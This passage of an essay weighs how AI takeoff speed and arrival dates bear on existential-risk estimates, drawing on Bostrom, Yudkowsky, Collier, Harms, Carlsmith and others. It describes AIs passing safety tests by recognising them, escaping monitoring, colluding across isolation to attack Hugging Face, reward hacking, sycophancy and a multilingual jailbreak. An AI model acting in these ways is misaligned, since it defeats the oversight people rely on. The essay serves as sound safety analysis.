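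Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably bad overall, at least if one counts future generations as well as people now alive. It would bring superintelligence sooner and let developers rely on brute force without understanding what they had built. It would also increase the hardware overhang and help small projects compete, and he expected such projects to be less careful. According to *Superintelligence 27*, one possible benefit of a faster intelligence explosion is a greater chance that a single decision-maker emerges.

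Sandberg and Shulman linked an overhang to a late date, while Bostrom linked it to an early one. Both can be right, because they were changing different things. If ideas are slow to arrive, AI comes later and finds more hardware waiting, but if hardware improves faster, AI comes sooner and still finds more of it. We therefore need to know why AI is late before we can say whether the delay makes takeoff faster:

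| Why AI arrives later | Time for safety research | Spare computing power at arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The necessary ideas are hard to find | More | More |
| The whole economy grows slowly | More | About the same |
| Computers improve slowly | More | Less |
| Governments pause AI but not chip-making | More | More |

Bostrom has since listed the last case among the ways a pause could backfire. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance explosively once it ends, and people would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

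### Weighing preparation against a faster takeoff

Suppose forty more years halve *m*, from 0.8 to 0.4, but a hardware overhang raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.9. With ρ at 0.3, the conditional risk falls by 28%, from 0.52 to 0.372. Better preparation alone would have halved it to 0.26, while the overhang alone would have raised it to 0.744.

The result depends heavily on how fast a takeoff we would expect without the delay:

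| Chance of an uncorrectable takeoff if AI arrives early | Risk if early | Risk forty years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.352 | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.372 |
| 0.9 | 0.744 | 0.372 |

Someone who expects an early takeoff to be slow could lose a good opportunity by waiting, because people would probably have had time to correct mistakes. An overhang matters much less to someone who expects a fast takeoff at any date, and they still gain from the extra research. In the first row, the harm from the overhang nearly cancels the benefit of the research, so the date hardly matters. But that result requires a slow early takeoff, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a fast one.

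Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought the benefits of delay outweighed the dangers. Bostrom expected several decades of preparation to reduce the risk significantly, and Yudkowsky wanted an extra twenty years. Sandberg and Shulman put more weight on the danger of a late takeoff, but only if software was the obstacle. In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned both a glut of hardware and the value of early research, but did not weigh one against the other.

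### Bostrom's timing model

None of these early texts contains an equation for how the risk changes with the date. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence does. If launching today carries a risk *P*₀ of killing everyone, and safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, then the risk of launching after *t* years is:

P(t) = P₀ · (1 − g)^t

The newsletter Import AI (2026) picks out the size of the risk and the speed of safety research as the key variables in the paper. Bostrom combines them with the number of years that people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence, he assumes an average of 40 more years. A successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving an average of about 1,400. The expected number of remaining years is then:

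E(t) = 40 · (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) · (1 − P(t)) · 1,400

The first part is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is 1,400 multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and by the chance that the launch goes well.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Launching now gives an expected 700 years of life. Waiting 9.4 years cuts the risk to about 19% and gives about 910 years, which is the maximum. Waiting 50 years cuts the risk to about 0.3% but gives only about 430 years, because fewer than three in ten people alive today would live that long.

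Bostrom calculates the best delay for many such combinations, including these:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
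| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

If waiting is worthwhile at all, the equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to a level that does not depend on the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 19%. Someone who starts at 99% should wait longer than someone who starts at 50%, but both should launch at about 19%. If safety work achieves nothing, launching immediately is best unless the risk is above about 97%, in which case it is best never to launch.

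These results depend on caring only about people now alive. Bostrom has said he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, and the paper leaves out an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be best for humanity's long-term future if they made that future safer. The results also change if people value later years less. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a discount of 3% a year changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

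In a more detailed version, Bostrom lets safety research speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study it and use it to help with the research. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The first sixteen months nearly halve the risk, while five years of earlier research at 5% a year would reduce it by only 23%. He therefore often recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before launching.

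The early writers gave reasons to doubt that such a pause would be possible or would teach people enough. In a takeoff of hours, nobody would have four months to study the system unless its developers had stopped it on purpose. Bostrom expects that a leader acting alone could pause only until a rival catches up, and he puts current leads at a few months. When he adds safety tests to the model, he assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. This conflicts with his earlier idea of the treacherous turn, because a misaligned AI that recognised the tests could pass them all.

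### A deadline that nobody knew

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen. Nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so they could not be confident that it would arrive within a few decades, but they also could not rule out unexpected advances. They concluded that safety plans should allow for such advances. They would have had no reason to plan for an earlier date if they had thought the date irrelevant.

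Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could do much to change the date. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him what he would do with the power to make laws. Yudkowsky did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. He imagined a secret, well-paid research project on an island, but even then the researchers would be working to an "unknown deadline".

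More recent proposals assume that governments could delay superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to escape human control if companies keep racing. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his plan for a verified agreement between the United States and China, under which superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Leading developers would also have to publish their alignment techniques, so that safety research would advance faster during the extra time.

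Yudkowsky and Soares now want an indefinite global ban, but Bostrom reads them as wanting someone to build superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. They suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help humanity through the transition. They expect almost certain disaster if anyone builds superintelligence soon, but they seem to think that enough time and better researchers could make it safe.

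The early writers thus thought the arrival date mattered, though they considered it unpredictable and largely outside their control. Yudkowsky preferred 2055 to 2035, which does not fit the idea that alignment was too hard for extra decades to help, although he never said how much those twenty years would reduce the risk.

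## Whether a single decisive attempt requires a fast takeoff

In 2006, Yudkowsky's claim that people would get only one attempt depended on a fast takeoff. In his later writing it mostly did not, but several critics think the claim still requires one. If they are right, anyone who comes to expect gradual progress should also become much less worried. If Yudkowsky is right, people can stop expecting a fast takeoff and still think the risk is high.

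### The case that it does

Early in 2019, a researcher at Bostrom's institute argued that much of *Superintelligence* depends on a discontinuity in AI progress. One AI can get a decisive strategic advantage only if it is far ahead of every other AI, which is less likely if they all improve steadily. Trial and error works if weaker AIs make the same mistakes first, while people can still correct them. A treacherous turn is harder if a clumsier AI has already tried to deceive people and failed. Without the discontinuity, all three steps in Bostrom's argument are weaker, and so is his conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

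That argument concerns the gap between the best AI and its nearest rivals. People could also lose control because of the gap between themselves and AIs in general, and that gap could open slowly. Christiano and Grace both expected that if companies used misaligned AIs throughout the economy, human values would gradually lose influence over the future, even if no single AI ever seized power. They did not commit to calling this an existential catastrophe.

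Faults in the AIs might go uncorrected even if people noticed them early, while the AIs were still weak. A fault that is easy to see can still be hard to fix, and companies may keep using an AI that is only aligned well enough to be useful.

Garfinkel also worked at Bostrom's institute. As Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still gave AI safety a high priority. In the interview he was discussing there, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he separated the sudden arrival of human-level AI, the "brain in a box", from an intelligence explosion afterwards. Either could happen without the other, and they would deprive people of different kinds of practice:

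| How human-level AI arrives | What happens next | What people can practise on |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | An explosion | Almost nothing |
| Suddenly | Slow improvement | Human-level AI, for years, but nothing close to it beforehand |
| Gradually | An explosion | AI somewhat below human level, but little above it |
| Gradually | Slow improvement | AI at every level on the way up |

Garfinkel thought that if powerful specialised systems slowly became more general, people would be less surprised and better prepared. One reader doubted that this would prevent a single AI from taking control. Even with many specialised AIs around, the first one that was clearly more general than a person might need only a modest jump to get ahead of everyone. Its success would depend partly on how well people could use the specialised AIs to defend themselves.

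In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier (2025) raised a similar objection to their recent arguments. She wrote that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one shot at aligning a superintelligence. She thought the claim that they get only one rests on the unstated assumption that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach anyone much about it. Most people working on the problem expect enough continuity for present research to be useful, which is why they do it. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky had once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but by 2025 they had spent plenty of time there.

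Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of the review that he didn't believe his arguments depended on a fast takeoff. Collier disagreed. She found it very hard to believe that, without some radical discontinuity, catastrophe was certain or every attempt to prevent it had to fail.

### The case that it does not

Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, replied in detail in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title). Harms agreed that slow progress would help, and compared it to fighting weak enemies in a video game before facing the final one. People could practise on AIs of roughly human intelligence, fail often and get better at alignment. But they would be practising an easier task. If an AI tries to take over the world and fails, it was too weak to succeed, so dealing with it gives nobody experience of an AI that is strong enough.

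Harms also thought Collier was wrong to link having one shot with having no relevant experience. Suppose astronomers find a killer asteroid so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers could use much of what they already know about spacecraft, but they would still have only one shot, because a miss would kill everyone.

The asteroid example shows that an attempt can be decisive even if earlier work is relevant to it. But relevant work can also give a single attempt a good chance of success, as with the moon landing.

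Harms also denied that continuous progress must be slow, citing *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues that extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion. Collier had cited the same scenario for the opposite purpose, because its AIs become more capable and more power-seeking over several years, and people get plenty of chances to catch them. Harms accepted that people would have such chances, but thought developers were already seeing a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make most of them change course.

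Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a story for their book about an AI called Sable, which defeats humanity. According to Harms, they deliberately made Sable unable to improve itself much until after it had won, to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Collier read the same story as a clear case of discontinuity. Sable's makers run it for sixteen hours overnight, during which it works out how to change itself through its own training and starts to think in a way they can't follow with their monitoring tools. It then escapes and takes over the world within months.

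Another participant defended the story on the grounds that earlier AIs in it had already thought about how to avoid retraining, and that Sable differs from them by three engineering advances, about as many as separate GPT-4 from GPT-5. The participant also quoted the book's explanation of why the monitoring fails: an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning may miss thoughts about lightning once the thinker understands electricity. Something similar happened with real AIs. Companies had trained them in English to refuse dangerous requests, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around this training.

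I think both sides are partly right about Sable. Its abilities could grow fairly smoothly and still cause a safeguard to fail all at once when they pass some threshold. So the story doesn't require a sudden jump in intelligence, but it requires the main safeguards to fail close together, before anyone can replace them. Gradual progress makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In a reply to Harms, Clara Collier conceded that she had been inaccurate, and had used the most extreme wording available, when she said that the book's argument depended on an intelligence explosion. The passage Harms quoted from her review now refers to a fast takeoff instead. She stood by the narrower claim that Yudkowsky and Soares need a radical discontinuity between the first general AI and earlier systems.

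She also thought gradual progress gave people a strong reason to believe they *might* be fine, which is enough to undermine a book that says everyone will die. She didn't think it guaranteed safety.

Harms also conceded that the book does not show that building a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. It may be easy to predict that a godlike AI would win if it had the wrong goals, but it is much harder to predict how good alignment research will be when someone first builds one.

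### Whether there has to be a critical try

Harms defined the dangerous system as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier objected that this definition assumes part of what Harms needed to show. An AI might outperform human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity, because some necessary steps may depend on things other than intelligence. For example, biologists had told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need many rounds of slow, real-world experiments.

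Collier added that an AI's ability to take over depends on its opponents as well as on the AI. The same system might defeat the world of 2025 but lose to a later world with better computer security and capable AIs of its own. The world has no time to change during a takeoff of days, but over decades it changes as the AI improves, so the first critical try could come much later than people expect, or never.

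One commenter on Harms's post concluded that there may never be a single system that people have to get right. If parents could genetically enhance their children, and each generation were more capable than the last, the enhanced people would gradually take over more jobs, wealth and political power, but there would be no single moment at which someone created "the superhuman". If AI develops like this, companies can release imperfect systems, watch them fail and fix the next version. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for instance, became notorious in 2023 for hostile replies to users, and such replies were rare in later chatbots.

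Others replied that people could lose control gradually and still pass a point of no return, perhaps long before they noticed. In 2025, one participant estimated that more than a tenth of the value of America's 500 largest listed companies depended on AI, and gave this as a reason a ban would be expensive. Another pointed out that this reason had hardly applied five years earlier and might be stronger in five more. If people come to depend on AIs faster than they learn to align them, they could lose the practical ability to correct the AIs even if no single step is large.

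### Four kinds of decisive advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, based on who would have to be able to take control. In one, which he calls unilateral, a single AI could do it. In another, several AIs could do it together. In a third, several AIs could disempower humanity without cooperating, if enough of them sought power at around the same time.

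| Kind of advantage | What has to happen for a catastrophe | Prospects for avoiding the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | People could keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | Every AI in some group tries to take over, and they work together | Harder, because people may need some of these AIs to restrain the others |
| Short-term correlation | Every AI in some group seeks power within a short period, even without a joint plan | Harder still, because preventing communication is not enough |
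| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

A fast takeoff mainly makes a unilateral advantage more likely, because it turns a small head start into a large lead. A slow takeoff makes this less likely, but it may lead to a coordination advantage instead. People might need one superintelligent AI to protect their computers from a superintelligent hacker, and another to supervise an AI assistant whose work they can't understand. No single AI could then defeat everyone, but the AIs might be able to if they joined forces.

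Carlsmith thinks this is hard to avoid, but not inevitable, if AI development continues unabated. People could rely partly on tools that have no goals of their own, or on defences strong enough that attackers need far more resources. They could also try to stop the AIs from communicating in ways nobody can monitor.

On this account, a slow takeoff would probably still include a first critical try, when some group of AIs could take control if they all chose to. But a catastrophe would require more AIs to be misaligned than in a fast takeoff. Suppose a takeover needs five AIs, and each has a 50% chance of being willing to join. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are willing is only about 3%. If developers trained all five by the same method and they share its flaws, it could be close to 50%. Having many AIs instead of one therefore makes people much safer only if the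 AIs don't all fail for the same reason.

AIs could act at the same time without coordinating in advance. A war or natural disaster might make it easier to seize power, which would tempt many misaligned AIs at once. One AI's rebellion could also prompt others to join, either because they expect it to succeed or because they expect people to restrict every AI if it fails.

The speed of events matters most when AIs act separately over a long period. In Carlsmith's example, one AI escapes from a company and starts copying itself, and another does the same in a different country six months later. If an AI escapes once a year and people take two months to regain control of it, they will usually face one at a time. But if one escapes every month and regaining control takes six months, about six will be loose at any moment.

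Carlsmith also points out that people won't necessarily know when they are making a critical try. A slow takeoff could make this worse in one respect, because the first AI that could help take over the world may look like an ordinary upgrade if each new AI is only slightly more capable than the last.

### Whether the world will have changed by then

Collier, crediting another reviewer, wrote that the world will probably look quite different from today's by the time someone builds a superintelligence, which helps explain the disagreement. That reviewer recommended the book to general readers but did not accept its thesis.

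The reviewer was fairly sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's techniques in today's world. But Yudkowsky and Soares often say, without that qualification, that everyone will die if anyone builds one. To get from the qualified claim to the unqualified one, they need another premise, and the reviewer considered two:

- Someone will build a superintelligence in a world very similar to today's. This could be because it arrives very soon, or because weaker AIs have hardly any effect on the world before it does.
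- The world may change a great deal first, but the changes won't affect the outcome. Several decades might pass, powerful AIs might be in use for years, and researchers might have far more experience in getting AIs to do what they want.

The reviewer believed the argument from a similar world until about 2020, then began to change position after rethinking takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when superintelligence will arrive, and they don't want to argue that weaker AIs will be unimportant. The reviewer therefore thought they must be assuming that the changes before superintelligence won't matter, and that they had barely defended this premise. The reviewer expected those years to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

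These premises have different implications for how the risk depends on arrival dates. If a superintelligence would be dangerous because it arrives soon, the risk depends on when it arrives. The risk also depends on the date if the danger is that a discontinuity leaves people with no practice on powerful AIs, unless research done beforehand is useless.

If no foreseeable change would alter the outcome, the risk doesn't depend on the arrival date, and takeoff speed has little effect. Suppose that, whenever the first dangerous system arrives, it has a 95% chance of being misaligned, and attempts to correct it if it is misaligned have a 95% chance of failing. The earlier formula then gives a conditional risk of 0.95 if a fast takeoff is likely (*s* = 0.9) and 0.91 if it is unlikely (*s* = 0.2). Someone with these beliefs could expect a ten-year takeoff and still forecast the same high risk for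 every arrival date.

Yudkowsky seems to have put some limit on the premise that no change will matter, since he wanted extra decades to prepare. In the discussion of Harms's reply, one commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence soon, without an unprecedented effort to prepare. So the changes they dismiss are the ones they expect if the world stays on its present course.

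The date could also matter less if early preparation has little effect. Garfinkel suggested in the interview that people can start work on a technology too early to influence it. An ancient Greek who knew about electric eels could not have done much to shape the electrification of the nineteenth century. Similarly, if advanced AI is many decades away, it may use very different technology and emerge among very different institutions. If only the last fifteen years of preparation are useful, people would be about equally prepared whether AI arrives in 2050 or 2080.

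Garfinkel also gave reasons to start early. Few people work on distant problems, so each person may have more influence, and norms set early can last. In the 1970s, scientists agreed on ethical rules for genetic engineering decades before its largest effects. Some of those norms survive, although they don't cover some of the experiments that now worry people most.

A slow takeoff might even make the arrival date less important. Suppose the chance of misalignment starts at 90%. Each year of research before takeoff reduces it by 1% of its current value, and each year of work with powerful AIs during takeoff reduces it by 10%:

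| Length of takeoff | Chance of misalignment if takeoff starts early | If it starts thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | 90% | 67% |
| Ten years | 31% | 23% |

Thirty more years of research reduce the chance by 23 percentage points if takeoff lasts a few days, but by only 8 if it lasts ten years, because people then do most of their learning after takeoff has started. The fast-takeoff explanation predicts the opposite. The result depends on people being able to learn much faster from powerful AIs than from weak ones, which is roughly what Collier expects and Harms doubts.

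### What people have learned from failures so far

Collier and Harms agree that people can survive the failures of weak AIs, but they disagree about how much those failures teach. By 2025, reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on a task without doing what its makers wanted, had provided some evidence on this. Several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, reward hacked blatantly in some cases. One participant in the discussion under Harms's post noted that the companies knew about the problem before releasing the models but could not solve it in time.

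The same participant said that reward hacking had since become less of a problem, and expected it to keep declining until AIs reached superhuman abilities. Collier thought companies could have solved it earlier if they had prioritized it. If so, the technical lesson was available, but companies had too little incentive to apply it. That would be encouraging about the difficulty of alignment, but less so about how well companies will respond to future warnings.

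People also learn less from a failure if they can't identify its cause. Collier had said that chatbots are sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them, because this keeps people engaged and so makes money. A MIRI employee replied that nobody knew this with much confidence. The leading explanation among alignment researchers was that companies train chatbots on human ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers that please them. If so, sycophancy should increase as companies optimise a model for better ratings.

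Sharma and colleagues tested this in 2023 on three kinds of sycophancy. Only one kind increased when they selected the answers that a model of human preferences scored highest, and two increased when they trained the chatbot further with reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was also substantial before that training began, which we would not expect from the explanation. A chatbot's makers might still reduce sycophancy without understanding it, but they would have less reason to expect the fix to work on a more capable model.

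The failures of 2026 were more serious. Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had taken unintended actions on real websites, with much smaller effects.

This is somewhat encouraging for people who expect to learn from gradual progress. AIs behaved dangerously while they were still too weak to do irreversible damage, and outside investigators were able to study how it happened. Cotra, one of the investigators, had badly underestimated the scale of the attack beforehand and had a more accurate picture afterward. Their early misbehavior also counts against the idea that misaligned AIs will always behave well until they are strong enough to win.

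But Harms's side can argue that experience did not prevent the attack. The agents had formed teams to cheat, so the attack was a larger version of a problem that companies had known about for more than a year. An AI that wanted to take over the world might also be more careful than these agents were. The attack also bears on Carlsmith's proposals. Preventing AIs from communicating is one of the main ways to stop them from acting together, and it failed here well before anyone had built a superintelligence. Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

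One incident can't settle how well lessons carry over. It would be more informative to see whether later, more capable agents cheat and collude less often when given similar opportunities. Even a clear improvement would be weaker evidence about agents that could tell they were being tested.

### From one attempt to a likely failure

A slow takeoff would probably still include a first critical try, but as in Carlsmith's bottled-water example, that doesn't make failure likely. The risk is the chance that a critical try ever happens multiplied by the chance that people fail it. Suppose the chance of a critical try is 95% in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one. If people fail 80% of critical tries in a fast takeoff, the risk is 76%. In a slow one, the risk is 56% if they fail 70% of the time, but only 8% if they fail 10% of the time.

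To defend the higher figure for a slow takeoff, Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that years of practice would leave people almost as likely to fail. One possible reason, which Harms suggested, is that weak AIs may avoid planning a takeover simply because they would gain nothing from it, so the first AI that could succeed might also be the first that seriously tries. Harms thought this might or might not happen, and that the uncertainty was itself a reason to worry.

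Another reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that existing safeguards are shallow tricks that an AI's deep abilities will eventually defeat. Collier objected that calling the safeguards shallow and the abilities deep assumes the conclusion. She asked what a deep solution would look like, how anyone could recognise one, and why an AI's technical skills, ability to plan far ahead and desire for power should grow together. If they don't, developers might get many of the benefits of powerful AI for years before building one that wanted to take control.

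There are also reasons to expect people to do better in a slow takeoff. One commenter suggested that by the time of a critical try, earlier AIs might have done much of the alignment research and helped to build better institutions, making success on the first attempt seem less unrealistic. Another doubted that people could stay in charge of this process. In chess, teams of humans and computers eventually became weaker than computers alone, because the humans made more mistakes. If the same happens in AI development, people will face growing pressure to leave the checking to AIs, and human safety will depend on whether those earlier AIs were aligned well enough.

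## How estimates moved when expectations about takeoff and dates changed

If the early estimates were high because people expected a fast takeoff, researchers who expect a gradual one should give lower estimates, and anyone who stopped expecting a fast one should have become less worried. Expected dates provide a second test, because people who work on AI safety now expect human-level AI much sooner than Bostrom or MIRI did. If the risk is the same whenever AI arrives, that change should have raised estimates of the risk by a fixed year, such as 2100, but not estimates conditional on human-level AI being built.

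### People who expect a gradual takeoff

A gradual takeoff can still be quick. In a 2018 essay, Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so a takeoff he calls slow might be moderate rather than slow on Bostrom's scale. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah likewise used the idea of a gradual takeoff to mean that an AI twice as capable as a person would come before one three or four times as capable, with no sudden jump to 10,000 times.

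AI Impacts interviewed Shah, Christiano, Hanson, Adam Gleave and Ernest Davis in 2019 because they were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Bergal (2020) noted in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect progress without a discontinuity. Shah, Christiano and Gleave gave a related reason for optimism, that people would probably fix problems as they appeared. Shah called slow takeoff "definitely a crux" and thought something would quite likely go wrong in a fast one.

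This is some of the clearest evidence that takeoff speed affects risk estimates, because Shah said what would change the estimate. The agreement among the five is weaker evidence. AI Impacts chose them for their optimism, so the interviews show that some optimists are gradualists, but not how common optimism is among gradualists. If 80% of all researchers expected gradual progress, regardless of their optimism, five picked at random would all be gradualists about a third of the time.

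Gradual progress also helps only if people respond to it. Shah expected developers to learn from failures instead of patching a broken system and releasing it again. Bergal thought MIRI's researchers disagreed with the optimists about this as well as about takeoff. Gleave was in between. He expected hundreds of times more people to work on the problem later but worried that AI researchers cared more about flashy results than about reliability.

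Some of Christiano's reasons for optimism had little to do with takeoff. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists two. He thought we should start out doubting that any particular problem would reduce the future's expected value by a tenth, and he saw several "saving throws", or further chances to avoid disaster. He also told Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, that there was no good evidence yet for confident pessimism. People who weren't worried in 2019 might therefore still become worried as AI approached human level.

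Hanson said that more and more people had distanced themselves from the fast takeoff scenario, but that he had not heard as many new reasons for working on the problem so early. If he was right, some people still believed the problem needed early work after dropping one of their main premises for thinking so. Others had reasons that never required a fast takeoff, such as Christiano and Grace's worry about a gradual loss of control.

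In 2023 Christiano published his own probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| AI that people built takes over | 15% |
| AI takes over later, after earlier AIs have built smarter ones | 7% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The second and third rows add up to the first. By "powerful", Christiano meant able to make human labour obsolete. The last two rows count ten years from the arrival of that AI, so they don't depend directly on when it comes. The 46% includes disasters other than takeover. One reader had thought this figure was closer to 20%, which shows how easily people compare answers to different questions. Christiano said to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

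Another reader put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if governance failed. This reader argued that governments would have to intervene on a massive scale if a small team could secretly reach superintelligence in a few months on a few processors, but that a smaller intervention might be enough otherwise. On this argument, a fast takeoff that needed little hardware would raise the risk even if it made alignment no harder, because governments would have less to regulate.

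Christiano replied that he had very little idea how real the problem of takeover was, and that someone confident it was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. This is close to the swapping test, because it keeps his gradual takeoff and replaces his uncertainty about alignment with confidence that it is hard. Doubling would raise his 22% to 44%. He gave no matching figure for a fast takeoff, so we can't compare the effect of takeoff speed with that of alignment difficulty.

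Other gradualists' estimates vary a lot. A reviewer of Carlsmith's report in 2021 gave a substantially lower estimate than Carlsmith, mainly because the reviewer thought people would find it easier to correct misaligned systems. The reviewer thought the disaster scenarios required either a very fast takeoff or many AIs that all deceived people for a long time. But in 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who rethought takeoff speeds around 2020 and now rejects the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at roughly 35%.

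Shlegeris also mostly accepts his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Multiplying this by his own probability of takeover gives about a 9% chance of extinction. The same person could therefore give an extinction estimate a quarter the size of their takeover estimate.

People who expect gradual progress are generally far less pessimistic than MIRI. But Christiano's and Shlegeris's risk estimates are higher than those most of FHI's staff apparently held in 2014, when the idea of a fast takeoff was more popular. Expecting a gradual takeoff lowers some people's estimates, but not necessarily to a low level.

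### Changes at MIRI

Yudkowsky and Soares would provide a better test if they had published probabilities regularly. Instead, there are a few figures and several changes in how they presented the argument:

| Year | Date | Part played by a fast takeoff | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Yudkowsky | Median around 2035 | The likelier outcome | No figure |
| 2016, Yudkowsky | Plans for 8 to 40 years ahead | Expected, but a large advantage would be enough | No figure |
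| 2021, Soares | 85% by 2070 | One AI could gain a decisive advantage by thinking | 77% by 2070 |
| 2022, Yudkowsky | None in the argument | Expected, but absent from the definition of a critical try | Survival close to impossible |
| 2025, both | None | Left out of the book's main story on purpose | Near-certain disaster if someone builds superintelligence soon |

They gave their most extreme estimates after they stopped basing their argument on a fast takeoff, which counts against the view that this premise alone kept their estimates high. However, nobody knows what number Yudkowsky would have given in 2013, so we can't tell from the table whether his estimate rose, or by how much. He may instead have become more willing to say what he already believed.

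The dates don't explain much either. His range of eight to forty years from 2016 covers 2024 to 2056, which includes his earlier median of 2035. The range was also for planning, so it may not match his forecast.

In April 2022, Yudkowsky gave as his reason that people were not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He had also treated the response to the coronavirus as a warning about how governments would handle AI. The reader who debated Christiano a year later reasoned similarly. That reader counted the pandemic and the race between AI companies as bad news, and some of the public response to calls for a pause as slightly good news.

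These reasons concern preparation (*m* in the formula) and people's willingness to correct mistakes (ρ), and they would apply at any takeoff speed. But the expected date may have influenced them. Someone who thinks there are ten years left can more easily conclude that nobody will finish the research than someone who thinks there are fifty, and Soares had said in 2021 that most of his hope came from having more time than expected.

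### Someone who still expects a fast takeoff

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, still holds something close to the early view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a small group to discover a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain. He thinks it could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run, with zero to thirty person-years of research. He guesses that training a human-level version would take about one gaming graphics card.

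In terms of Bostrom's equation, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be very low once someone has the right idea, so progress would be fast even if research effort stayed the same and AI did not improve itself. Most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models instead believe that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI will supply enough optimization power to outweigh it.

He thinks superintelligence is "probably" 5 to 25 years away and says his decisions would be much the same at either end of that range. Even if it were 25 years away, he would still think he was much more likely to die from it than from all other causes combined. In early 2026, he reluctantly told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he put the overall probability of doom at 90%.

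Someone can still expect a fast takeoff, give a wide range of dates and estimate a severe risk, as Byrnes does. But he also feels strongly that it would be better for AI to arrive later, because alignment researchers are making progress but are nowhere near ready. He expects the risk to be severe at both ends of his range, but not necessarily equal.

His case also shows why it is hard to credit the fast takeoff with the 90%. One belief, that a new kind of AI is coming, leads him to several bad conclusions at once:

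- Takeoff will be fast, since little research separates the first impressive system from a superintelligence.
- Governments won't be able to regulate it, since tens of thousands of groups could afford the hardware.
- Alignment will be harder, since the new AI won't get its abilities by imitating human writing, and he expects it to be much more prone to scheming.

If Byrnes gave up the belief, he would give up all three together. He told Shapira that he was the more pessimistic of the two because he expected this change. Shapira had been impressed by how capable and obedient AI coding agents had become, and had grown slightly more hopeful. Byrnes had much less reason to grow more hopeful, because he did not expect the dangerous AI to resemble those agents.

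A somewhat longer takeoff would not reassure Byrnes. He thinks that even if mediocre human-level AIs spread around the world for five years before superintelligence arrived, it could still defeat or outbid all of them. He says progress would have to be far more gradual than he finds plausible for this to change.

A critic replied in the comments that a weaker, less efficient version of the new AI would come first, and that companies would smooth the transition by combining it with language models. Even in Go, where a single program learned to beat the best players without human examples, machines had taken many years to go from amateur to champion. The critic estimated that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing. If the critic is right, people would get some practice with the new kind of AI before it became dangerous,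 which Byrnes thinks they won't.

### Surveys of safety researchers

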